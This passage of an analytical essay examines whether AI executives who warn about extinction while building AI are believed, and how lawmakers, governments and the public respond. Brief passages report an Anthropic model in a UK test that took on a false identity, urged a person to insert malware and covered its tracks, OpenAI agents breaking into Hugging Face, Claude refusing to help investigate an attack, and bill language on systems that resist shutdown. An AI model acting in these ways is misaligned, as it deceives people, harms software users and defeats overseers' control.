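A signal that requires sacrifice should persuade people because it shows what the speaker really believes. Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues tested this in *Credibility-enhancing displays promote the provision of non-normative public goods* (2018).

Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues studied a programme in 58 Connecticut towns in which local volunteers encouraged residents to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme themselves recruited 62.8% more residents than those who hadn't. The exact figure deserves some caution, since a near-final draft covered 56 towns and gave 38%. Volunteers who bought panels may also have been keener to begin with. To account for this, the team used differences in whether volunteers' roofs were suitable for panels, which have little to do with enthusiasm, and still found an effect.

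The team then ran three randomised online experiments. In the first, 200 people rated how likely they were to install panels, from 1 to 7. The average was 5.06 if the volunteer had installed them and 3.97 if he had only recommended them. In the third, with 1,206 people, there was a similar but smaller effect for four other unusual habits, such as buying only second-hand goods.

In the second experiment, which is the important one for AI, 399 participants learned what the volunteer had said when he thought he was speaking in confidence. Their average likelihood of installing panels was 4.89 when he hadn't installed them but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had installed them but privately thought they were no good. Once people knew what he believed, it made little difference whether he had followed his own advice.

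This suggests that building AI weakens a leader's warning mainly because it makes people doubt that he believes it. If they had good evidence of his private views, his work on AI should matter less. Coxon's account of how executives talk in private is evidence of that sort, but the public hears it secondhand. Macmillan's social psychology textbook describes how advertisers stage private conversations because overheard messages are persuasive, so listeners have some reason to be suspicious of seemingly private talk.

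### Arguing against one's own interest

Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams showed in 1966 that even a disreputable speaker can be convincing if he has nothing to gain. They gave people an argument about how much power the courts should have and attributed it to either a criminal or a prosecutor. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts. But he was effective when he argued for stronger law enforcement, as Rozenberg Quarterly's chapter on persuasion notes, and did about as well as the prosecutor.

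A criminal obviously loses if the courts get tougher, but it is much less clear that Amodei loses by warning about AI. Critics say his warnings attract investors and bring in rules that suit Anthropic. A listener who agrees with the critics has no reason to trust him more for giving the warnings, but one who thinks they frighten customers away has the same reason to believe him that Walster's participants had to believe the criminal.

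So both effects depend largely on what the listener thinks the speaker believes. The warning suggests that he fears AI, and the building suggests that he doesn't. Listeners give more weight to whichever they find harder to explain in some other way. Someone who accepts that a careless rival would otherwise take over can see why he would build AI despite fearing it, while someone who sees the warning as a sales pitch can see why he would give it without being afraid. The same interview with Amodei could therefore make one viewer more afraid of AI and another more cynical about it.

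### What researchers have tested on AI

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its present harms (such as bias), or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which still concerned them more.

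This counts against the distraction charge, since a study with so many participants would probably have detected a large effect. But Hoes and Gilardi measured people's worries straight after reading, while many critics are complaining about lawmakers and newspapers. A committee that spends its morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on biased hiring software, even if its members worry about both. Hoes also qualified her conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

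People can also be worried without doing anything about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that years of talk about extinction haven't produced lasting public pressure. They think people avoid the subject of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see how the warnings relate to their lives. They tested messages on 1,063 people and recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead of extinction. Several of them work for organisations that campaign on AI, which gives them an interest in finding messages that mobilise people, but also a reason to want the right answer.

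In the third study, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience before and after a real event. Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave a short talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026, answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and took questions. Both surveys asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that AI companies carry on largely unimpeded.

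Among the 89 people with matched answers, the median answer rose from 50% to 70%. People chose from ranges such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so the median could only move in jumps. The average rose less, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, 9 raised their answer and none lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their answer, and 2 lowered it.

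The survey had no control group, and people who go to hear a talk based on a book with that title are not typical. They may also have felt obliged to give a higher number after listening to Soares for an hour. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk, though he and Kestin list most of these problems. The survey shows that an hour of argument can change some newcomers' views, at least immediately afterward.

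Soares leads a research institute that doesn't build frontier AI, so audiences couldn't object that he was building it himself. Hoes and Gilardi varied the headlines, and Trippenbach and colleagues varied the messages. None of the three studies compared speakers, so they don't show whether an audience would have reacted differently to Amodei.

### How far the climate results carry over

The wasteful climate researcher could have followed his own advice at any time, and turning down his heating wouldn't have handed his work to a more wasteful researcher. But an AI leader who stops alone may be replaced. This gives him an excuse the researcher lacked, so audiences might forgive him more.

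The difference is smaller than it first appears, though, because one researcher's heating has no measurable effect on the climate, so he too could have said that his restraint would achieve nothing. In the experiment, he gave no reason at all. We therefore don't know how participants would have responded to a good excuse, which an AI leader almost always offers.

Other differences could make audiences judge the AI leader more harshly. The researcher's large house had nothing to do with his research, but the AI leader builds what he warns about and profits from it. He is closer to a tobacco executive who warns about smoking than to a doctor who smokes. Real leaders also have reputations, and a participant who already dislikes Altman won't judge him with as open a mind as they would a fictional professor.

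The finding about partial reform may be the most useful to a company head who wants people to believe him. The researcher regained his credibility by cutting down to two flights a year, without giving up flying entirely. In AI, the equivalent might be a lasting limit on the size of new models or a long delay that costs the company money, rather than a two-week pause after an accident.

If contradictory conduct by AI leaders had the same effect, it would reduce support for an AI law by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale. That could matter in a close vote, but most supporters would still back the law. The figure is only a rough starting point, because it comes from paid online volunteers who were younger and more liberal than the country as a whole and answered minutes after reading about a fictional man.

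### An experiment that varies the speaker

Researchers could test this directly by showing everyone the same warning and changing only who gives it. There is a model for this in climate research. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2019), in *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications*, gave 1,850 people one of two climate appeals and attributed it to one of four sources. For AI, the four speakers could be:

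| Speaker | Acts against the warning? | What the speaker may lose by warning | Inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of a company that is still building | Yes | Customers, unless the warning attracts them | Yes |
| Head of a company that has paused | Much less | The same, on top of what the pause cost | Yes |
| Former employee | No longer | Future jobs, perhaps shares | Yes, up to the day they left |
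| Academic | No | Little | Limited |

A fifth group should read no warning, so that researchers can tell whether any of the speakers changes readers' minds. The speakers should be fictional, and the pause has to be described specifically, for example by saying that the company stopped training larger models six months ago while its rivals carried on.

The comparison between the builder and the leader who paused is the most informative, because they differ mainly in conduct. If the academic persuades more people than the builder, we won't know whether it is because he has no product, because he doesn't contradict himself, or because people trust universities. The researchers could also give half of those who read the builder's warning his reason for building, that a less careful company would otherwise take his place. If he then persuades as many people as the leader who paused, the public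 accepts the excuse. They could also tell some people that the builder's shares fell after he spoke and others that they rose, to test whether he gains trust by appearing to speak against his interest.

As in a poll, participants should answer questions about the danger and their support for a particular law before any about the speaker. They should then rate his sincerity and his fitness to run an AI company separately, instead of giving him a single credibility score.

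The experiment would have to be fairly large. Attari and colleagues had about 300 people in each group, which gave a standard error of about 0.07 points for the difference between two groups. That was enough to detect an effect of 0.2. If the effect for AI were half as big, researchers who wanted an 80% chance of detecting it would need a standard error of about 0.036. The error shrinks with the square root of the sample, so each group would need:

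300 × (0.07 ÷ 0.036)² ≈ 1,130 people

Five groups would require about 5,700 people, roughly half as many as Hoes and Gilardi recruited. The two additions would require more people, because each splits the builder's group again.

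## How lawmakers and governments have answered

Lawmakers have the power to act on these warnings, and they usually give reasons for what they do. Officials have reached very different conclusions about company heads who warn about AI and keep building it. Some want a law. Others tell the companies to stop or to fix the problem themselves, suspect the warnings are a tactic, deny the danger, or trust the industry to regulate itself. JD Vance has given several of these answers.

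### A reason to legislate

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Altman testified to a US Senate subcommittee. Its chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, read him his own 2015 sentence about the greatest threat to humanity's existence. According to *Some quotes from Tuesday’s Senate hearing on AI*, Blumenthal then suggested a milder meaning: "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". CNN (2023) reported that Altman agreed there would be an impact on jobs and said that dealing with it would need "mostly action by government".

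A senator asked Altman about a warning Altman had written about the end of humanity, but both of them talked about employment. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist testifying beside Altman, pointed out that Altman still hadn't told the senators his worst fear. Altman then said that if the technology goes wrong, "it can go quite wrong" (CBS News, *Father of ChatGPT*, 2023), but he didn't specify an event, probability or date.

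Blumenthal welcomed Altman's warning and called him "very constructive" for drawing attention to the pitfalls, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). He said Congress had failed to act on social media and now had an obligation to act on AI "before the threats and the risks become real". He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks, give independent researchers access and pay for the harm they cause. Josh Hawley, the senior Republican, wondered whether AI would turn out more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, warned that Congress wasn't designed for rapid change and that the Senate's purpose was to "slow things down".

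Durbin's remark has held up best. Two months later the same subcommittee heard from Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, and extinction took up much of the hearing, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing discussing AI*. At a later hearing, Blumenthal promoted a legislative framework he had written with Hawley. "Make no mistake, there will be regulation", he said, according to his office's *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*. By December 2026 Congress had still not passed a safety law for frontier models.

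Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont wants to go much further than Blumenthal did. In September 2026 he and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligence. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) quotes him telling the Senate in early December that "it is insane to continue building" a technology that many of the most knowledgeable people say we can't control. The bill would write that objection into law, and if every American company had to stop, none could say that a careless American rival would take its place.

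Sanders relies mostly on scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton for this argument, so he doesn't need to trust Amodei or Altman to make it. He cited Hinton again in November, after Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned in a post that people could lose control of self-improving AI. Wang works for Zuckerberg, who has long played down such fears. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Wang's post also led Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona to ask how many more engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it acted.

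*Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that the proposed ban would pause work on any system trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations until a federal review process is running, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. According to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026), the ban's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to speed up AI research, to get into secured systems without permission, and to keep running when someone tries to shut it down. If any one of these abilities were enough, the ban would cover models that exist today, since OpenAI's agents have already broken into Hugging Face. If a system had to have all of them, a company might keep a dangerous model legal by making sure it lacked one.

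John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, proposed a narrower law that would make companies build a "kill switch" into their models. Legislators can support this without deciding whether Amodei is sincere or how likely extinction is. The switch would help most when a misbehaving model runs only on its maker's computers and somebody notices in time. It would help much less if the model had copied itself elsewhere, or if the company had let anyone download it. It also wouldn't slow the race, which is the problem Amodei says he most needs the government to solve.

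### Vance's Frankenstein argument

Vance has made the most developed official case against regulation. On the *All-In Podcast* in September 2026, he asked why people at the frontier of AI say they have built Frankenstein and then propose a "one-world governance structure". If they are building Frankenstein, he said, they should stop. If "the cat is out of the bag", they should build defences and give them to the businesses that need them. In either case, NDTV quotes him as saying, they should "look inward" instead of asking the government for regulation.

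Vance rejects Amodei's proposals but, unlike many others who reject them, accepts his motives. He said that everyone he knew had told him Amodei was "very earnest", and that Amodei's position was neither cynical nor about regulatory capture. He accuses Amodei of recklessness instead, because he thinks that someone who sincerely believes he is building a monster has all the more reason to stop.

Much of this is right. A company doesn't need a law before it takes precautions, as the pauses of 2026 showed. Vance also made a specific complaint about defences, that companies were "desperate" for protection against the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest models but couldn't get access to it. Claude's refusal to help Hugging Face investigate the July attack is a similar case.

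Sharing such tools is risky, though. A model that finds flaws in a bank's software for the bank to fix can also find them for a thief, so the developer has to decide whom to trust. Defences against hacking would also do little against an engineered biological virus. And Anthropic can't give its customers a defence against an uncontrolled superintelligence if, as Hubinger says, it doesn't yet have a plan for dealing with one.

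The argument is weakest on rivals. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein has none, so if he had stopped in time, there would have been no monster. Amodei has competitors, and he asks for a binding rule because stopping alone wouldn't stop them. If Vance wants only the frightened companies to stop, he is asking them to leave AI to the companies that aren't frightened. If he wants all of them to stop together, a law could bring that about.

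He probably doesn't want them all to stop. Blaze Media's *'Full pedal to the metal'* reports that he told the radio host Glenn Beck that American dominance in AI was critical for military defence. If every American company took his advice about Frankenstein and stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, based on an estimate by Scher and colleagues. His advice is therefore more useful as a criticism of Amodei than as a policy for the United States.

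People who agree with Vance can answer this criticism by saying that the rivals who matter most are Chinese and that no American law would bind them. That is a serious objection to a halt in the United States alone, but a weaker one to compulsory audits, which might not delay American companies much. They can also repeat David Sacks's point that Amodei and Altman have nobody ahead of them to fear. This is partly true, because their two companies could slow down together without falling behind anyone else, but each would still have to trust the other.

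Zuckerberg's answer is that liability gives a company a reason to be careful whatever its rivals do. Liability could work well to prevent harms like the hacking of a hospital, but it would do little to prevent a disaster so large that the company couldn't pay for the damage.

The most direct answer is the second half of Vance's own argument, which is that if someone is going to build dangerous AI whatever Anthropic does, effort spent on defence may do more good than a rule that rivals will evade. This approach accounts for rivals, but it gives up on preventing the danger and works only if defences are possible. A government can also work on defence and regulate companies at the same time. The Week quotes the journalist Shakeel Hashim, who called the race a prisoner's dilemma and said that government exists "to set a floor on acceptable corporate behavior".

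Some critics think Vance isn't really trying to settle the question. *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028* (Galbraith, 2026) presents his position as a model for Republicans who want to move beyond Trump. That may be true, but it doesn't make his argument wrong.

### Suspicion, denial and self-regulation

Vance was more suspicious when he spoke to reporters that month. He said it felt "a little bit weird" that so many frontier companies were begging the government to regulate them, and that it seemed like "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to Sunil (2026), in *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*. This could be consistent with what he said on the podcast. He may trust Amodei but not the other companies, or think that an honest man's proposal could still shut out competitors. He concluded only that "we just have to be careful", which is good advice for anyone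 reading a company-drafted bill but doesn't tell a legislator whether to pass it.

Sacks had been blunter in October 2025, when he was still in the White House. After Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published an essay about his fear of the systems his company was building, Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and blamed the company for a rush of state laws. His charge was about Anthropic's motives, so it should be judged by the company's lobbying record.

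President Trump denies the danger. After the September warnings, he wrote of a "sick conspiracy" against AI and data centres, called the alarm a "hoax", and said that a slowdown would help only China, Cyprus Mail reported. He also wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. In the same post, which Sunil quotes, he said his administration had stopped AI people such as Amodei from doing bad things. These last two claims are hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax, because if there were no danger, AI shouldn't need a guardrail and his administration would have had nothing to stop.

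Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned about the effects of regulation more than he denied the danger of AI. He said that industries can "self-regulate" and that rushing to regulate would mean losing "the race to China", The Week reported. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous could still agree with him if they fear a Chinese lead more. But Johnson recommended self-regulation days after several of the companies had said they couldn't manage the danger separately. Zuckerberg agreed with Johnson, but Amodei and Altman had asked for more than self-regulation.

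### The White House accord and Vance's later remarks

On 29 September, Trump signed an accord on AI safety with Altman, Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, Huang and Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. AP reported that it calls for internal and external auditors to assess safety, and that Trump has described his approach as "self-policing". According to Vedomosti's *Вэнс сравнил попытки регулировать ИИ с мерами во время пандемии COVID-19* (2026), developers are also to meet regularly to work out common practices, but the accord isn't legally binding.

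Huang and Zuckerberg had both rejected an industry-wide slowdown that month. They and Amodei signed the same accord, so it probably asked for little that any of them would mind, and their signatures don't show that they now share his fears. The accord still had some effect, since OpenAI cited it in November when signing agreements with four outside assessors. But a voluntary accord doesn't protect a careful company if a careless rival ignores it. Nat Purser, whose research institute supports compulsory audits for frontier developers, told AP that oversight gets harder as models get more powerful.

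Around the time of the signing, Vance said that AI wouldn't become Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks (IANS, *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance*, 2026). In an NBC interview published at the start of October, he again said that the risks were real, but he thought the mood resembled the panic during COVID and that the government's measures might be out of proportion. He said that developers should bear the main responsibility and that too much regulation might shield them from it, Vedomosti reported.

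The COVID comparison can support either side. Vance had in mind a government that did too much. The writer Stephen Witt, quoted in The Week, was reminded instead of the pandemic's first months, when a few public health experts raised the alarm and Trump dismissed them. Neither comparison shows whether governments are more likely to do too much about AI or to act too late.

Vance's point about liability is stronger. A company that has met every official standard may be able to argue in court that it did all the law required, and some bills would explicitly grant that protection. But legislators can also write laws that make suing easier. Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy have proposed one that would make the developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking, and Representative Lori Trahan has proposed another, according to Crowell & Moring. Someone who wants developers to bear the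 responsibility has good reason to support such bills, and a journalist could ask Vance whether he supports them.

By December he sounded calmer still. He told students in Alabama, "Superintelligence, I really believe, will be just fine", as long as people stayed in control of the machines. The New Republic's *JD Vance Says Robots Are Threatening Free Speech in Bizarre Address* explains that the White House now uses "superintelligence" as a name for AI in general. He may therefore have meant only that AI will be fine, which is a much milder claim than that machines more capable than any human will be. In the same speech he asked Congress for a law to protect free speech from AI, so he doesn't object to every law about AI.

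### Congress since the elections

Congress did very little before the November elections. Everett and Gold (2026) wrote in mid-September, in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that the window to act in time was "essentially shut". Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* that Kennedy, Sanders and Hawley all had bills, but senators said none was moving. CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the recess until Congress had passed safeguards. The only measure with a plausible chance of passing was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026).

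Democrats then won both chambers, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The new Congress meets in January, when any bill that the old one hasn't passed will expire and its sponsors will have to introduce it again. These are some of the main proposals that Crowell & Moring describe:

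| Bill | Sponsor | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Sanders and Casar | Bar the release of superintelligence, and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency exists |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Representative Ted Lieu, Democrat | Make companies keep the ability to shut their systems down, and let the Homeland Security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents |
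| FRONTIER Act | Representative Jay Obernolte, Republican | Require audits and incident reports, and let the Commerce secretary suspend work on a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk" |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Hawley and Murphy | Make developers and operators liable for hacking by AI agents |
| Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act | Senator Shelley Moore Capito, Republican, and others | Change federal permit rules and protect electricity customers from data-centre costs |

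The bill on permits and electricity had made the most visible progress, with the Senate voting 73 to 25 on 9 November to advance it. None of the four safety bills had become law by early December, and AP found no clear consensus on which ideas would reach a final bill.

The FRONTIER Act, which had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, illustrates the difficulty. Trahan, who wrote it with Obernolte, is now reworking it to add disclosure and audits for recursive self-improvement, and to override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, say she may go ahead without Obernolte, who hasn't agreed to the changes.

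Losing Republican votes could defeat a bill. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so 56 Democrats need four Republicans. If Trump vetoed a bill and every member voted, Congress would need 67 senators and 290 representatives to override him, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and as many as 31 in the House. A weaker bill that Trump would sign may therefore get further than a stronger one that he would veto.

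Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker, hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their own jurisdiction. Members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which already has more than two dozen members. They plan to help write bills and to advise Congress quickly when an AI system malfunctions.

### Britain, the European Union and China

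Britain chose to inspect AI models before deciding whether to regulate them. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, met Altman, Amodei and Hassabis in May 2023, and his office said they had discussed existential threats. In a speech that October, he said Britain wouldn't "rush to regulate", but that governments shouldn't rely on companies "marking their own homework". He set up a state institute to test the most capable models.

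Government testing is a sensible answer to a warning from someone with a product to sell, because the government can find out for itself how a model behaves. The Week describes one such test, in which a UK agency found that an Anthropic model took on a false identity, tried to persuade a person to insert malware into open-source software, and covered its tracks when it failed. But testing doesn't oblige a company to act on the results. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won that election, but the government's *Artificial intelligence update* of September 2026 listed no bill on frontier AI.

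The European Union has binding rules. Under its AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk. A company that passes this threshold has to test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Sanders and Casar's bill uses the same threshold but would make the company stop. The European Commission first proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the extinction statement, so the warnings can't be the reason the EU has a law at all.

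Chinese state media accused Amodei of Cold War tactics meant to preserve an American monopoly on the best AI, Cyprus Mail reported. Yet China has proposed safety duties for developers, official standards, security assessments and outside testing. Chinese officials can see a use for such rules even if they doubt Amodei's motives, and they have their own reasons for wanting control over what AI companies do.

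Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue with China. These measures don't limit what either country builds, and they are far from the "one-world governance structure" that Vance had mocked that month. But a company can't negotiate with Beijing on behalf of the United States. By opening the talks, the administration accepted that some of the danger needs an agreement between governments, which is hard to reconcile with telling the companies to look inward.

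### What a new law would and wouldn't prove

Whether a law passes doesn't prove whether lawmakers believed the warnings, as the debate over chip exports shows. Amodei has long asked for tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China, and in November members of both parties tried to add such limits to the annual defence bill. Lau and colleagues attribute that attempt to a scandal involving Huang. They report that he had admitted to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence, which turned attention to how the administration had handled chip sales. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, cited Huang's conduct rather than the risk of extinction when she told AP why Congress had to pass laws.

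Elections can mislead in the same way. In one exit poll, 56% of voters said that AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. The question combined AI with data centres, so it can't show how many voters were thinking about extinction. Landes reports that about 33 of 45 local measures restricting data centres passed, while Crowell & Moring count more than 40 that did. Landes says those voters mostly cared about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. A new member of Congress who promises to rein in AI may be responding to those concerns.

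Inaction is just as ambiguous. A Republican who votes against the Sanders bill may think the danger is imaginary, may fear China more, or may not want to anger Trump or the industry's political funds. Vance vouched for Amodei's sincerity but rejected his proposals, which shows how little a politician's position on regulation reveals about whether he trusts AI leaders. If Vance changes his mind, his motive will be hard to judge too, because his party has just suffered what PBS News' *Vance tells GOP to 'stop licking our wounds' after losses* (2026) calls a historic defeat, and he is considering a run for president.

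Statements an official made before the political pressure changed are better evidence of sincerity. At a hearing in May 2023, more than three years before an election in which AI featured heavily, Blumenthal called for AI safeguards and Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make if AI might kill everyone. A legislator who took up the subject in November 2026 may be just as sincere, but it will take longer to tell.

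## Whether quoting extinction odds makes the risk acceptable

Some critics fear that casual talk of "10%" or "25%" leads to normalisation, in which people come to see a risk they once thought intolerable as ordinary. A legislator who hears that AI has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and does nothing, may have decided that the risk is worth running, or she may have heard such figures so often that they no longer alarm her.

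On the website for If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a "cultural normalization of extreme risk" among AI researchers who casually trade p(doom) figures. They were struck by an interview in which Amodei put his own figure at 10 to 25% and said this left a 75 to 90% chance that "everything goes fine". If a bridge had a 10 to 25% chance of killing even one person, they write, an engineer would regard opening it as closer to homicide than to normal practice.

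At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Stuart Russell said it was a "total dereliction of duty" for governments to let private companies "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth", Fortune (2026) reported. His image is easier to grasp than a percentage, though he wasn't objecting to p(doom) talk. A revolver with one bullet in six chambers has about a 17% chance of firing, which is within Amodei's range.

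Quoting extinction odds may instead alarm people and make the risk harder to accept. Axios reported in September 2026 that the public was hearing the odds as a safety alarm rather than a thought experiment.

### From in-joke to interview question

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a 2009 comment on LessWrong, a website for people interested in reasoning and AI. In 2011 readers of the same site asked Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, how likely humans were to die out in the year after AI roughly matched them. He answered, "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%". When people used to stating their beliefs as odds give a range that wide, they are mainly admitting that they don't know. In 2023 Jan Leike gave an even wider range, more than 10% and less than 90%.

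The term p(doom) spread after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. That summer the magazine Fast Company told readers how to calculate their own score, and in December the New York Times called p(doom) a "grim new A.I. metric". An Australian rock band named its record label after the term in 2024. By 2025 interviewers were asking the heads of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for their p(doom).

Insiders could ask one another what a figure assumed, but interviewers often stop once they have the number. Some critics of the term "p(doom)" think that giving a figure mainly shows that the speaker belongs to a group that takes AI risk seriously. A listener who hears it that way has little reason to act on the risk.

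Yudkowsky and Soares object to researchers who calmly give odds of catastrophe and go back to work. Their objection can't be to the numbers alone, because they quote such odds too. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, collects scientists' figures and cites a 2022 survey of 738 people who attended two AI conferences, 48% of whom saw at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome.

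### How people might get used to the odds

Habituation is the simplest explanation. People respond less to something that keeps happening without consequence, the way people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. If people habituate to p(doom) figures, fear should fall as the figures spread, and the people who hear them most should worry least.

YouGov's polls give only partial support for this. In April 2023, 46% of 20,810 American adults said they were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. The share had dropped to 36% by late 2024, as habituation predicts, but it was back up to 43% in June 2025, according to summaries of a YouGov survey. In the 2024 poll, MarketingProfs reported, 49% of those who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned, well above the average. Worried people may read more about AI, so this doesn't show that knowledge causes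 fear. But if hearing about the danger had made people indifferent to it, we would expect this group to be less concerned than average.

Hearing odds of extinction could make people more worried or less. In an experiment on anchoring, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman spun a wheel that they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65. If odds of extinction have the same effect, someone who would have guessed 0.1% may guess 5% after hearing Hubinger's 10%, and become more worried. Critics usually mean the opposite effect, in which 10% sounds good after 25%. Psychologists would call that a contrast effect, and it should mostly affect people who have already heard a higher figure.

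The wording of odds can also affect how people respond to them. In 1982 Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Radiation was chosen by 18% when the results were given as survival rates (for example, 90 of 100 patients live through surgery) and by 44% when the same results were given as death rates (10 of 100 die). Amodei's phrase "everything goes fine" may likewise make his odds easier to accept, even for someone hearing them for the first time.

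The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term psychic numbing for our failure to feel more as the number of victims grows. In an experiment he published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, people gave about twice as much money to help one named hungry girl as they gave after reading statistics about millions. Yudkowsky similarly wrote in 2006 that people who would be horrified by a child's cancer discuss human extinction "with perfect calm". On this explanation, eight billion deaths won't feel much worse than eight million, whether or not speakers quote odds.

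Slovic's other research suggests that the odds should frighten people. He found that people fear a hazard more if it is unfamiliar, potentially catastrophic and beyond their control. Many people fear nuclear power more than medical X-rays for these reasons, and superintelligence has all three traits.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan described the normalisation of deviance within an organisation, not among its audience. NASA's engineers had found that hot gas was damaging rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets, which the design didn't allow for. They studied the damage, decided it was within a safe margin and kept flying. After later flights they compared new damage with the damage they had already accepted, so the standard moved a little each time without anyone having to break a rule.

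We would expect the same process to lead an AI company to treat each incident it survives as a reason to carry on, and to loosen its written limits. Anthropic did drop its 2023 pledge to pause, and OpenAI resumed its largest training run within weeks of learning about the Hugging Face attack. But both companies stopped some work after their accidents, and OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own tests.

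NASA's managers had come to believe that the shuttle was safe, whereas Hubinger says publicly that AI may kill everyone. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports that Coxon told the BBC that people building AI are "genuinely frightened" and that some had looked at rural property. If Coxon is right, insiders have got used to working under the threat but still fear it. More evidence of danger might have stopped NASA's managers, but it may not stop people who already accept that the danger is real.

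### Alarm without much change in behaviour

The alarm of September 2026 is the best evidence that odds don't reassure people. Figures that researchers had quoted for years horrified many people who had never heard them. But Amodei had given his 25% on stage a year earlier without causing similar alarm. This time there had also been a resignation, a colleague's public support for it and a summer of AI attacks. So the odds may have alarmed people because somebody had acted on them.

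The episode doesn't rule out habituation either, because habituation takes time and many of the people reacting were new to the subject. We would have to see how they respond after hearing many such warnings.

People who think the public has become resigned to the risk can cite an October 2025 survey. Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI "will destroy humanity", and 20% said very likely and 34% somewhat likely, or 53% combined after rounding. The survey also found that 58% had used a chatbot, and that 85% of those users had found chatbots helpful. Use has continued since. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 51% had used AI to research topics they were curious about, although trust in AI remained low.

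The published totals show only that at least 11% of American adults both expect AI to destroy them and use it anyway, because 53% are in one group and 58% are in the other. The true overlap is probably much larger.

The 53% is also less reliable than it looks. The question was about "some point in the future", which could mean centuries away, and the published answers didn't include "not sure". On whether AI would be good or bad for humanity, 13% said they weren't sure. And 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, while 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control, so at least 24% must have said both. Those two answers are barely compatible, which suggests that many people were giving quick impressions.

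Even a person who firmly expects AI to destroy humanity has little reason to give up ChatGPT, because quitting would hardly change the odds. She may also think that today's chatbots are harmless and fear only later systems. Her use of a chatbot shows that she finds it useful, but it doesn't show that she accepts a 10% chance of extinction.

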